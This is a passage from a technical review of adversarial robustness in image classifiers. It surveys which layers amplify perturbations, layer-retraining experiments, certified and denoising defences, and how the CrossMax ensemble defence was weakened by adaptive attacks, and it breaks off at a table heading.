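Sun and colleagues' experiment shows both effects in the same networks under the same attack. They also used the class centres to detect attacks, flagging an image if its activations had low similarity to the centres of every class. They left out the last layers, where the classes form tight clusters. On the ResNet-20, the test flagged 80.3% of the attacked images, while the middle blocks still gave the correct class for over 40%. But the whole procedure lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.0% to 82.8%.

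How far the activations move and whether the label changes are separate questions even in the layer just before the output. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks on MNIST, three of them normally and the others on attacked images. They divided the average movement of an image's representation by the typical distance between two clean images. The table gives the results at their largest budget, under FGSM:

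| Training | Loss of accuracy | Relative movement |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| on steps along the gradient, scaled so that the largest pixel change equals the budget | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| on FGSM examples | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

The training in the second row reduced the movement by more than a quarter but the loss of accuracy by only about a sixth. FGSM training halved the movement and reduced the loss of accuracy by more than three fifths. The exact ratios may not carry over to convolutional networks, because these networks are fully connected with only two hidden layers, and Ismalej and colleagues measured the movement after compressing the activations to three dimensions.

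A network can also misclassify an image without abnormal activations. Siddiqui and Breuel found that after adversarial training, the clouds for clean and attacked images matched closely and had the same dense regions. Some attacks on those networks still succeeded, probably by turning one normal kind of feature vector into another. Similarly, detectors that look for unusual hidden features can often miss attacks designed to evade them, as *GraphRectify* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Siddiqui and Breuel's separate clouds therefore describe ordinary attacks on undefended networks and don't generalize to all attacks.

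### What happens after an attack on a middle layer?

The disagreement is harder to resolve for attacks on hidden layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan made 512 attacks against the probe at one layer and tested the probes at all the others. They show results for attacks on layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53 in their numbering, again at 8/255. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer and also dropped at nearby layers, but distant layers mostly kept their accuracy. They describe the layers as roughly split into early, middle and late groups, where an attack on one group has little effect on the other two.

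*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) had reported a similar pattern in a DenseNet-121, a VGG-19 and a ResNet-50. It trained classifiers on the features of several hidden layers and measured how much an attack raised the probability of its target class at each layer l:

disruption = p(target | features of x + δ at l) − p(target | features of x at l)

Attacks on the earliest layer disrupted the early layers more than the deeper ones, while attacks on the output most disrupted the last layers of the attacked network. A companion paper, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020), reports that the class probabilities at the best hidden layer for transfer attacks correlated weakly with those at the output.

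Yu and colleagues found the opposite when they developed the LAFEAT attack. They took a normally trained WideResNet, a ResNet with more filters per layer, and ran 10 steps of PGD against a classifier they had attached to its 17th convolutional layer. They compared the 32 most active channels of six layers on clean and attacked pictures of aeroplanes. The activations differed throughout the network, with larger differences in deeper layers, and the network gave the attacked pictures the wrong labels. Yu and colleagues also attacked single blocks of seven defended networks with 100 steps. Many of these attacks also made the network's final output wrong, including some on blocks well before the end.

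The altered activations are no more of a problem for the probe results than Siddiqui and Breuel's are. The wrong final labels are, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan's late layers kept their accuracy when the attack targeted a middle one. But the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Fort and Lakshminarayanan | Yu and colleagues, ordinary network | Yu and colleagues, defended networks |
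|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-152, first trained on ImageNet | WideResNet-32-10 | seven CIFAR-10 defences |
| Input to the hidden classifier | every activation | average of each channel | average of each channel |
| Steps | not stated | 10 | 100 |
| Result measured | accuracy of probes at other layers | activations and final label | final accuracy |

In all seven defended networks, 100 steps of PGD against the output left robust accuracy 19 to 76 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. The output gradients guided the attack poorly, so gradients from a hidden classifier could guide it better. An undefended ResNet-152 doesn't have this problem, so a method that works on these defences may not work on it.

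For the ordinary WideResNet, the hidden classifiers may matter most. A probe that takes every activation as input has a separate weight for each position in a feature map. If a map has four positions with probe weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1, changing the activations by −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 lowers the probe's score by 0.4 but leaves the map's average unchanged. A classifier that uses only the average gives the same score, so an attack has to change the average to fool it. Such a change is probably more likely to affect the final label, since these networks also average their last feature maps. This is a conjecture, because neither group compared the two kinds of classifier.

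Training could also contribute. In the full set of layer-to-layer attacks, Fort and Lakshminarayanan kept the ImageNet network frozen and trained only the probes on CIFAR-10. The later layers of Yu and colleagues' WideResNet, by contrast, had learned to use its middle features for the classes under attack. *NEO-KD* (2023) shows that training can change how readily attacks transfer between layers. It studied networks with outputs at several depths and attacked one output at a time. When all outputs were trained to match the same predictions from a teacher network, attacks on one output fooled the others more often. Training the outputs to match different predictions made such transfer rarer.

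The loss and the number of steps may account for some of the rest. Yu and colleagues' attack keeps raising the hidden classifier's loss after its answer is wrong, which can make the disturbance larger than necessary. The attack made the probe at the attacked layer of the ResNet-152 misclassify every image, but an accuracy of zero doesn't measure how far the attack went beyond that point.

The direction of the disturbance matters too. Huang and colleagues also enlarge the disturbance at a hidden layer, and their attack transfers well to other networks, but they start from an existing adversarial example, an advantage that an attack on a probe lacks. Attacking the same middle layer of one network through both kinds of hidden classifier, with equal losses and step counts, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the classifier.

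## Are the early layers the source of the weakness?

To test whether different weights in a layer would have prevented an error, researchers freeze the weights of some layers, reset the others to random values, and train only the reset layers, with or without adversarial examples. Comparing a layer's activations on clean and attacked images can't answer this question. Two studies that retrain networks this way conclude that the early layers matter most for robustness. But in one of them, the later layers of some networks largely make up for vulnerable early ones, so the weakness can't lie wholly in the first few layers.

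### Retraining on one side of a cut

Siddiqui and Breuel divided VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 into six modules, placing the boundaries where the feature maps shrink. They started with a complete network that had received either ordinary or adversarial training, then chose a boundary and retrained everything before it, or everything after it, with the other method. They used 7 steps of PGD at 8/255 for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They tested the results with 200 steps of PGD.

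On CIFAR-10, a network was robust only if its early modules had received adversarial training, either originally or during retraining. Retraining just the first two modules in the ordinary way removed an adversarially trained network's robustness and hardly changed its accuracy on clean images. Siddiqui and Breuel also tried every combination of modules in ResNet-18, and none made up for leaving out the first ones.

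Moving the cut through ResNet-18 one layer at a time showed that the first layer brought the largest gain and that the gains levelled off after the first seven. Those seven layers hold only about 3% of the network's weights.

The early layers in this experiment are close to the input, but their values can depend on a large part of the image. Siddiqui and Breuel used the same ResNet design for all their image collections, and in its ImageNet form the first filters and the pooling layer shrink a 32×32 image to 8×8 before the first residual block. A value after seven convolutional layers can then depend on a square 67 pixels wide, by the receptive-field formula, which is wider than the whole CIFAR-10 image. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of a ResNet, the same seven layers reach only 17 pixels.

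On ImageNet, Siddiqui and Breuel tested only ResNet-50 and found that the modules they call mid-level also mattered. These are the second, third and fourth residual stages, which contain 39 of the network's 50 layers. They suggest that the first modules have too few weights to provide robustness on such a large dataset. The ImageNet network was also trained differently, with single-step attacks at 4/255 and no clean images during retraining. Their conclusion that retraining only the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" fits CIFAR-10 much better than ImageNet.

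They also reset single layers of a ResNet-50 without retraining. In an ordinary network, resetting a layer near the input tended to make the network noticeably more robust. They took this as a sign that training creates the weakness in those layers, but it is weak evidence. A reset layer no longer matches the layers after it, and a gain measured with only one type of gradient attack may reflect a less useful gradient rather than real robustness. Networks with entirely random weights also have adversarial examples, so resetting a layer can't remove the weakness by itself.

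### Why accuracy hid what the loss showed

Bakiskan and colleagues moved the cut one layer at a time through a VGG with 14.7 million weights and a ResNet with 11.2 million, both on CIFAR-10. They trained with 10 steps of PGD at 8/255 and tested with 100 steps.

They first froze the early layers of an adversarially trained network and trained the rest normally. With the first five convolutional layers of the ResNet frozen, accuracy under attack was 1.43%, compared with 48.38% for the fully robust network, so by this measure the five robust layers gave almost no protection.

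Under attack, the cross-entropy loss was 38.05 for the ordinary network but only 19.77 for the one with five robust layers. Accuracy measures only whether the label is right, while the loss also depends on how confident the network is in the wrong label. In a two-class example from Bakiskan and colleagues, the label is wrong whether the network gives the correct class a probability of 49% or 1%, but the loss is 0.71 at 49% and 4.6 at 1%.

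With ten classes, a loss as large as 38 is within 2.3 of the wrong class's lead in logits. The five robust layers thus roughly halved that lead, but almost never brought it down to zero. As Bakiskan and colleagues froze more robust layers, the loss fell along a nearly exponential curve, steeply at first and then more slowly, while accuracy rose mainly in the later part:

| Robust layers kept, ordinary training after them | Loss under attack | Accuracy under attack |
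|---|---|---|
| none | 38.05 | 0.00% |
| first 5 | 19.77 | 1.43% |
| first 9 | 10.74 | 12.47% |
| first 13 | 6.80 | 29.34% |
| all 17 convolutional layers | 2.32 | 45.05% |
| whole network | 1.63 | 48.38% |

Which layers matter most here depends on whether we measure loss or accuracy. The first five layers account for about half of the fall in the loss, while the last twelve account for nearly all of the rise in accuracy.

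The loss is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the scale of the logits. As a control, Bakiskan and colleagues froze the early layers of an ordinary network and retrained the rest in the ordinary way. All these networks had 0.00% accuracy under attack, but their losses ranged from 35.9 to 58.0 depending on how many layers were frozen. Two networks that are equally easy to fool can therefore differ by 20 in loss, which is why the paper compares each mixed network with a control that has the same number of frozen layers. With five layers frozen, the control's loss was 44.22, so the robust layers still made a large difference.

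### When later layers compensate

The mixed networks differ in which part is robust and also in which part adapted to the other. Bakiskan and colleagues tested both orders. The table gives the ResNet's accuracy under attack for three kinds of mixture, with the cut after the stated number of convolutional layers:

| Cut after | Robust early part frozen, ordinary rest | Early part trained adversarially to fit a frozen ordinary rest | Ordinary early part frozen, rest trained adversarially |
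|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00% | 9.33% | 47.11% |
| 5 | 1.43% | 13.58% | 43.10% |
| 7 | 6.86% | 26.72% | 24.50% |
| 9 | 12.47% | 29.83% | 17.45% |
| 11 | 23.85% | 44.08% | did not learn |
| 13 | 29.34% | 45.81% | did not learn |

The last column is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the weakness lies in the early layers. The first five layers received only ordinary training and then stayed fixed. Yet adversarial training of the remaining layers raised accuracy under attack to 43.10%, only about five points below the fully robust network. The later layers could therefore learn to cope with most of what the first five did to the attacked images.

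With seven ordinary layers frozen, ResNet's accuracy fell to 24.50%, and with eleven the rest of the network failed to learn at all. Bakiskan and colleagues think that by then the disturbance has grown too large for the later layers to learn from what they receive. They link this to the perturbation-to-signal ratios, which rose through the ordinary network. VGG failed with fewer frozen layers. Its accuracy was 33.45% with two ordinary layers frozen and 22.65% with three, against 42.46% for the fully robust version, and it could not learn with four. ResNet's skip connections may explain part of the difference, but the two networks differ in other ways too.

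The middle column most closely matches Siddiqui and Breuel's adversarial retraining of early modules. It also shows that robust early layers can protect an otherwise ordinary network, but the gains level off after about eleven layers, compared with seven in their work. At seven layers, the mixed network also misclassified nearly half of the clean images. Different receptive fields may explain some of the discrepancy, since Siddiqui and Breuel's seven layers already cover the whole picture. They also mixed clean images into the retraining and used a different optimiser.

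The first two columns show how much the two parts depend on each other. Seven robust layers gave 6.86% when the later layers had trained on top of them without attacks, and 26.72% when the early layers had learned to suit the later ones. Training without attacks can evidently build a fragile classifier on robust features. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) formalizes this problem by defining semirobustness, a measure of robustness for part of a network. Semirobustness is not enough alone, because each later layer must also depend sufficiently on that part.

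### One ordinary layer in a robust network

Retraining a single layer avoids the problem of choosing a cut. Bakiskan and colleagues took the adversarially trained networks, reset one layer, and gave only that layer ordinary training. Accuracy under attack fell much further when the layer was near the input:

| Layer with ordinary training | ResNet, from 48.38% | VGG, from 42.46% |
|---|---|---|
| first convolution | 14.09% | 11.62% |
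| second convolution | 15.99% | 2.14% |
| sixth convolution | 15.79% | 20.73% |
| last layer (linear) | 45.05% | 38.51% |

One layer out of fourteen was enough to remove nearly all of VGG's robustness. Accuracy is a fair measure in this test because most of the accuracy values are well above zero.

In the reverse experiment, adversarially training any single layer of an ordinary network left its accuracy under attack at or below 10%, the level expected from guessing. This result, and the finding that a single early layer can break a robust network, are what one would expect if robustness needs many layers to work together. They don't show that the first layer is the source of the weakness in ordinary networks.

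Each experiment was run only once, so a difference of a point or two between neighbouring layers may be due to chance, but the large drops are not.

### Noise inside the network

An earlier study approached the question by disturbing hidden layers during training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, fed the network clean images and added a disturbance r to the input of each chosen layer's activation function. Despite the name, this noise isn't random. It follows the gradient of the loss at that layer:

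r_(t+1) = (1 − η) · r_t + (ε/k) · g_t / ‖g_t‖

Here g_t is the gradient, k is the number of steps and η sets how quickly older noise fades. Backpropagation computes these gradients anyway, so the method adds little computation.

On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 was most robust when the noise went into only the first four layers. Noise in a single layer helped less the deeper the layer was. In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced the batch-normalisation means and variances of one layer with those of an ordinary network, which did more damage when the layer was an early one.

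However, they made all these comparisons with FGSM, a single-step attack, and their ranking of layers might not hold under a stronger one. Under white-box PGD, VGG-16 had an accuracy of 28.9% with their method and 41.4% with ordinary PGD adversarial training. One of their results also fits the general rule poorly. When they fixed the seventh layer and tested which layer to pair with it, the thirteenth and last convolutional layer did best.

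Their theoretical argument for the early layers is another product bound, so it doesn't show that the noise actually grows.

### Do large filters in the first two layers amplify the attack?

*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) attributes the weakness to the first two layers. It describes adversarial training of ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 12/255, and compares filter norms across layers, since a filter with a larger norm can amplify a change more. The average norm was much larger in the first two layers than in the rest, and the paper calls those layers the "sole suspects" for passing perturbations on.

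A filter's norm is again only an upper limit, and batch normalisation can cancel its scale. The norms may also be hard to compare between layers, because the paper treats each kernel as a square matrix covering one input channel, while a complete filter combines one such matrix per channel. If every matrix has norm 1, a filter over the 3 colour channels has a norm of about 1.7, and one over 512 channels about 22.6.

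All the curves describe adversarially trained networks. In ResNet-18, the largest filter norms in the first two layers rose steadily with the training budget, so the networks with the largest early filters had trained against the strongest attacks. If large early filters caused the weakness, one would expect adversarial training to shrink them.

The same paper tests this more directly by rounding a layer's outputs, which removes small changes. Rounding after the first layer of one ResNet-18 raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 19.37% to 24.48% when the attack did not account for the rounding. Accuracy was only 20.78% under an adaptive attack, which replaces the rounding with a plain copy during backpropagation, so most of the apparent benefit came from misleading the attacker.

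### Repairing activations instead of weights

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) corrects a network's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It records how often and how strongly each unit responds to clean and attacked inputs. It sets units that respond only under attack to zero and moves others to a value typical of clean inputs. It then keeps the corrections that gain more accuracy on attacked inputs than they lose on clean ones.

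Across their models, repairing a single layer brought about 85% of the improvement that repairing every layer did, and Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that early layers contribute most. Only three of the five models classify images, and only two of those are convolutional. The other two detect malware from lists of program features. The table shows accuracy under PGD for the image networks and under attacks made for malware detectors in the other two:

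| Network | No repair | First layer only | Best single layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember, malware, fully connected | 0.05% | 77.16% | the first | 84.34% |
| Cuckoo, malware, fully connected | 52.58% | 87.85% | the first | 87.85% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 3.50% | 65.80% | the first | 73.76% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 3.96% | 15.36% | 29.26%, after the second convolution | 36.33% |
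| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 7.15% | 11.10% | 60.73%, second residual stage | 63.29% |

The evidence for the claim about early layers comes largely from the fully connected networks. In the MNIST network, the "first layer" is the list of pixels, so repairing it means cleaning the image. In ResNet-18, repairing the first convolution gave about 7% of the total gain, while repairing the second residual stage alone gave nearly all of it. Under FGSM, repairing the third stage helped most. Repairing the last stage or the final pooling did almost nothing, so the layers where repair helps are in the middle of this network.

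The ResNet-18 results also depend on a detector that decides which inputs need repair, and the attacks were standard ones, not adaptive attacks designed to get past both the detector and the corrections. The accuracies are therefore better evidence of where standard attacks have effects that can be corrected than of how robust the repaired networks are.

### Robustness that fades during training

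Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, compared the features of clean photographs with those of the same photographs after natural corruptions such as noise, blur or changes in contrast. In the first layers of a ResNet-18, the two sets of features were most alike early in training and then grew steadily less similar. In deeper layers, the similarity did not decline steadily.

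Keeping the shallow layers close to their early state made a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet more accurate on corrupted photographs. Freezing those layers after an early phase of training, while the others continued to train, raised accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%. Returning them to an earlier state partway through training, and then changing them only slowly, raised it to 43.1%.

Yang and colleagues tested robustness to corruptions, which they distinguish from adversarial robustness. Corruptions such as fog and sensor noise, unlike gradient attacks, are not chosen to suit the network's gradient. Their experiments show that ordinary training can make the first layers less stable in one respect. Finding out whether the same layers also become easier to attack would need a gradient attack on networks frozen at different stages.

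### What a layer makes impossible for the layers after it

The result of retraining depends on how well the training goes. Another approach is to work out how well the best possible later layers could do. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, start from a measure by Bhagoji and colleagues that treats the first layers as a feature extractor. For two images, it finds the smallest perturbation size that lets an attacker change both so that the extractor gives exactly the same output for each. If the images belong to different classes and that size is within the attacker's budget, no later layers can classify both attacked versions correctly, because they receive the same input for both.

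If an extractor never gives two different inputs the same output, later layers could in principle undo everything it does and recover the pixels. The measure therefore treats such an extractor as perfectly robust, however badly it distorts the image. It attributes weakness only to layers that reduce the number of dimensions, which most hidden layers of a convolutional network don't do. The first layer of VGG-16, for example, turns 150,528 numbers into about 3.2 million, so the measure can't show whether that layer is a source of weakness.

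Wang and Cullina add a random linear projection after the layer, which mixes its many outputs into a smaller set of numbers. An invented example shows why this helps. Two images are the points (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the extractor multiplies the second number by 100. It loses nothing, so the attacker can make the outputs equal only by making the images equal, which means moving each one by 5. Now let the projection add the two outputs:

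score = x₁ + 100 · x₂

The scores are 0 and 10, and the attacker can make them equal by moving each image only 0.05, almost entirely along the second axis. If the extractor had not changed the second number, the attacker would have to move each image about 3.5. The projection reveals a direction that the extractor has made far too sensitive, even though a perfect later layer could have corrected for it.

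*Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) explains that random projections approximately preserve the distances within a fixed set of points, with high probability. Clean images that are far apart in feature space therefore tend to stay apart. But an attacker can look outside that fixed set for new points that collide.

With the projection, the measure also gives non-trivial results for intermediate layers, so it can be used to compare how suitable each representation is for a robust classifier. A poor score means that a layer's output is hard to use safely without careful correction. The network's actual later layers may still make that correction, but the score doesn't reflect this because the projection takes their place.

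### A working repair does not locate the fault

The invented layer from the previous section shows why a successful repair can mislead. Its first number separated cats from dogs, and the later layers subtracted 0.6 times the second number, which an attack could make large. Setting the second number to zero (an early repair) or changing the weight of 0.6 to zero (a late one) makes the network classify the attacked image as "cat". An experimenter who tried only the early repair might conclude that the fault was in the early layer, although the second number caused the error only because the later layers subtracted it.

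Retraining the early layers would also tend to work better than retraining the later ones even if every layer contributed equally to the weakness. Retraining the early layers can change everything the later ones receive, while retraining the later layers can use only what the early ones pass on. If the early layer in the example had output just the combined score, an attack that moved a cat to (4, 15) would produce 4 − 9 = −5, exactly the score of a typical clean dog, and no later layer could tell the two apart.

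Because of this asymmetry, a failed repair of the later layers is informative, but only if it failed because information was lost. In Bakiskan and colleagues' ResNet, the first five ordinary layers kept enough information for the later layers to reach 43.10% accuracy under attack. With nine or more ordinary layers, the failure is harder to interpret. The maps at that depth still contain many more numbers than the image, so the necessary information may have survived and training may have failed to find weights that could use it, or the information may have been lost. Searching for pairs of attacked images from different classes with identical activations at that layer would help separate the two explanations.

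## Can a network be made to stop the disturbance?

If attacks succeed because layers enlarge the disturbance, a network whose layers cannot enlarge it should resist them. If the error arises only near the output, the predictions of earlier layers should be able to correct it. Researchers have built defences on both ideas, so each defence also tests an explanation. But some defences only make adversarial examples harder to find, and often a second research group had to discover this.

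### Limiting the gain of every layer

The product of the layers' spectral norms limits how much any disturbance can grow. A designer can therefore divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm during training, so that no layer has a norm above 1. ReLU and non-overlapping max pooling don't enlarge a disturbance either, so in a plain network of such layers the change in the logits can never be larger than the change in the pixels.

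This makes it possible to prove that small perturbations cannot change a label. The cat photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 0 has a margin of 2, so its label can change only if the logits move by at least 2/√2, or 1.41. Any perturbation with an L2 length below 1.41 therefore leaves the label unchanged. Such a proof, called a certificate, also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A network's certified accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly and for which a certificate covers the whole perturbation budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

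An L2 certificate gives weak protection against L∞ attacks. A perturbation of 8/255 at every value has an L2 length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, so the margin would have to exceed 2.46 to certify the image against it. On an ImageNet crop, the margin would have to exceed 17.2.

Dividing the weights by their norms doesn't by itself make a network more robust. In the earlier two-layer example, the layers diag(2, 0.5) and diag(3, 0.5) become diag(1, 0.25) and diag(1, 0.17). The disturbance on the first axis keeps its length of 0.01, but the signal shrinks from 1.005 to 0.108, so the relative disturbance still rises from 1.0% to 9.2%. The logits and the margin shrink with the gain. Training then has to restore the margin by making the layers' gains more equal across directions. If both layers had a gain of 1 on both axes, the relative disturbance would stay at 1.0%.

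The distance between photographs also limits their margins. In a network that never lengthens a disturbance, the cat score's lead over the dog score can change by at most √2 · D between two photographs that are D apart. If one shows a cat and the other a dog, their margins can add up to at most √2 · D, so similar-looking pictures of different classes cannot both have large certificates.

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without limiting how much any layer can amplify a disturbance. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, by Jie Zhang and colleagues, describes the method. The designer trains the network on noisy images, then combines its predictions for many noisy copies of each test image, perhaps 1,000. The certificate is probabilistic, and each classification requires running the network once for every copy.

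### A denoiser trained on the logits

Liao and colleagues tried to stop the amplification from outside the network. Their first denoiser cleaned the pixels, but the remaining disturbance grew again on its way through Inception v3. They therefore trained a second one to minimise

‖f(denoised image) − f(clean image)‖₁

where f gives the logits of the frozen classifier. Against their attacks at 16/255, accuracy rose from 14.4% without a defence to 69.2%, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%.

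The denoiser seemed to generalize beyond the network and classes used to train it. The version made for Inception v3 also protected a ResNet, whose accuracy rose from 38.4% to 71.7%. When Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser on 750 of the ImageNet classes, it still gave 65.7% accuracy on the other 250. A related version, trained to restore the last feature maps, won a 2017 competition against 106 other teams.

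However, these attacks did not account for the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network. Because the denoiser is a differentiable network, they could backpropagate through it to the pixels. Ordinary PGD with a budget of only 4/255 lowered accuracy to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded every time.

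The defence also failed against attackers without this access. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports a test of the competition winner against the five best attacks from the same competition, with a budget of 32 on the 256-level scale. An image counted as correct only if the network classified all five attacked versions correctly. Accuracy was 0.04%, and rose to 13.4% when the two most harmful attacks were excluded.

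Liao and colleagues showed that suppressing the disturbance at the top of the network restores the correct label for the kinds of perturbation the denoiser was trained on. This supports their account of how those attacks worked. But a denoiser adds layers that have their own sensitive directions, which an attacker who knows about them can exploit.

### Adversarial training and the strength of its attack

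Adversarial training doesn't target any layer. It changes what the whole network learns, by solving a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

choose θ to minimise the average over training images of [ max over δ within the budget of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, the program first holds the weights fixed and runs an attack such as PGD to approximate the inner maximum. It then holds the attacked images fixed and takes one gradient descent step on the weights. An attack of 30 steps needs 30 extra backward passes, so training takes about 30 times as much computation as usual. Training a ResNet-152 this way on ImageNet took Xie and colleagues about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

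The obvious saving is to use fewer attack steps, but this can go badly wrong. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps at 8/255. They then tested it with a strong attack that tries every wrong class:

| PGD steps in training | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
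| 1 | 0% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 45.9% | 87.7% |
| 8 | 46.0% | 87.2% |
| 16 | 46.1% | 86.8% |

With one or two steps, the network had learned to defeat the short attack instead of becoming robust. Qin and colleagues traced this to the shape of the loss, using the largest error of the straight-line formula within the budget:

γ = max over δ of | loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − Σ_i g_i δ_i |

γ was around 10 after training with one or two steps and around 0.1 after training with four or more. With one or two steps, the loss curved so sharply near each image that its gradient was a poor guide to where the adversarial examples were, which is an unintended form of gradient masking.

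Qin and colleagues then added γ to the training loss, along with a penalty on the rise that the straight-line formula predicts. Together, the two terms limit how far any perturbation within the budget can raise the loss. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained this way with two-step attacks had a robust accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 39.7% after adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255, however, the new method did no better than adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, and its accuracy on clean images was only 51.2%.

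Both methods constrain the loss at the output but don't directly constrain the hidden layers. Even so, several of the layer-by-layer measurements found that adversarial training makes the disturbance grow less inside the network. This fits the amplification account, although the smaller disturbance could be a result of whatever makes the network robust rather than the cause of its robustness.

### Denoising blocks inside the network

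Xie and colleagues had seen stray responses in the feature maps of attacked images, and they designed blocks to average them away. In their best version, the new value at position i is a weighted mean over all positions j in the map:

y_i = (1/C) Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) · x_j

Here x_j is the list of channel values at position j, the weight f is larger for positions with similar values, and C makes the weights sum to 1, so a stray response at one position blends with the values at similar positions. A 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels, and a skip connection adds the result to the block's input. Xie and colleagues put four such blocks into a ResNet-152, one after each residual stage, and trained the whole network adversarially at a budget of 16 on the 256-level scale.

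The blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under 10-step PGD and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000-step PGD. The attacker could compute gradients through the blocks, so this was a much harder test than the one Liao and colleagues used. Xie and colleagues also trained a control with the same 1×1 convolutions and skip connections but no averaging. The control was less accurate than every version with averaging, so the extra weights alone don't explain the gain. Removing the 1×1 convolution from the full block lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 45.5% to 36.8%, presumably because averaging also removes useful signal.

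All these white-box attacks aimed at a wrong class picked at random. With 1,000 classes, a random target usually looks nothing like the picture, whereas an attacker who accepts any error can turn one breed of dog into another. Qin and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the published networks, using 1,000 images and the same budget of 16/255. Accuracy fell to 7.5% with the blocks and 6.3% without them, a gap that could be chance with so few images. At 4/255, in networks that Qin and colleagues trained themselves, accuracy was slightly lower with the blocks (38.9%) than without them (39.7%).

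Adversarial training therefore produced nearly all of the gain in robustness. The blocks added about three points against attacks with random targets and had no clear benefit against untargeted attacks. The stray responses are real, but averaging them away removes little of the vulnerability.

### Asking every layer for its opinion

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built their defence on the finding that, after attacks on the output of a ResNet-152, probes at most of the hidden layers still classified the image correctly. If those probes still classify an image as a dog when the network's output is "car", a vote among the layers' predictions should recover the right answer.

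They also put a fixed front end, modelled on biological vision, before the first trained layer. The human eye makes tiny involuntary movements and sees less detail away from the centre of its view, so the brain receives many slightly different versions of a scene. The front end imitates this by making copies of the image at 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels. It adds noise, small shifts, and changes of contrast and colour to the copies, enlarges them to full size, and stacks them into an input with 12 channels instead of 3.

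Coarse copies remove fine patterns. A 4×4 copy averages 64 pixels into one, so if an attack raises half of them by ε and lowers the other half by the same amount, the average doesn't change. But the attacker can raise all 64 by ε, which raises the coarse pixel by the full ε. The front end pushes attacks towards broad patterns without shrinking the perturbation budget.

To combine the layers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan avoided a plain average, because one layer with extreme logits could dominate it. Their method, CrossMax, has three steps. Suppose two hidden layers still favour "cat" and an attack has given the last layer an extreme preference for "dog":

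| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer A | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| layer B | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| last layer | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| average | 2.3 | 8 | 0 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The average gives "dog". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all its logits, so the rows become (0, −2, −4), (0, −1, −3) and (−20, 0, −20). It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which changes only the ship column, to −1, 0 and −17. It takes the middle value of each column, and "cat" has the highest. With more layers, the released code takes the third-highest value instead.

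Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without any adversarial training. Adding some adversarial training raised the reported figures to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Perturbations made against the network also looked like parts of the target class, as earlier researchers had seen in truly robust networks.

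### How the ensemble fell to 11%

Jie Zhang and colleagues retrained the defence from the released code. Their CIFAR-10 version classified 88.9% of clean images correctly, and 61.8% under AutoAttack. The networks behind the 72% figure were larger or had trained for longer, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them, so nobody has attacked those networks directly.

Two simple checks suggested that this number was too high. The first was a plot of the loss around an image, in the direction of an adversarial example and in a random direction, which showed a surface full of spikes. For the second, the testers replaced the last layer with one for which every image had an adversarial example nearby, and ran the original attack again. It should have succeeded every time, but succeeded in only 60% of cases.

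CrossMax caused part of the trouble. In the example above, the cat's combined lead over the dog depends on layer B alone. If an attack reduces the cat's lead in layer A from 2 to 1.5, the combined lead stays at 1, so the gradient does not reflect that progress. Once layer B changes enough, the combined lead starts to depend on a different layer, and the gradient changes abruptly.

Jie Zhang and colleagues got round this by computing the attack on a copy of the network that averages the layers' logits, so that every layer affects the output. They then tested the resulting images on the real defence.

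The other trouble was randomness. Each run of the network adds new noise, so each gradient partly reflects noise that will be different next time. The standard remedy, called expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over K runs:

g = (1/K) Σ_k ∇ loss(x, y, noise_k)

Suppose the true derivative for a pixel is 0.01 and the noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single run gives the correct sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, which raises this to 84%. The testers used up to 100 runs per step and found no consistent gain beyond that.

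The table shows the robust accuracy as they added each change to PGD:

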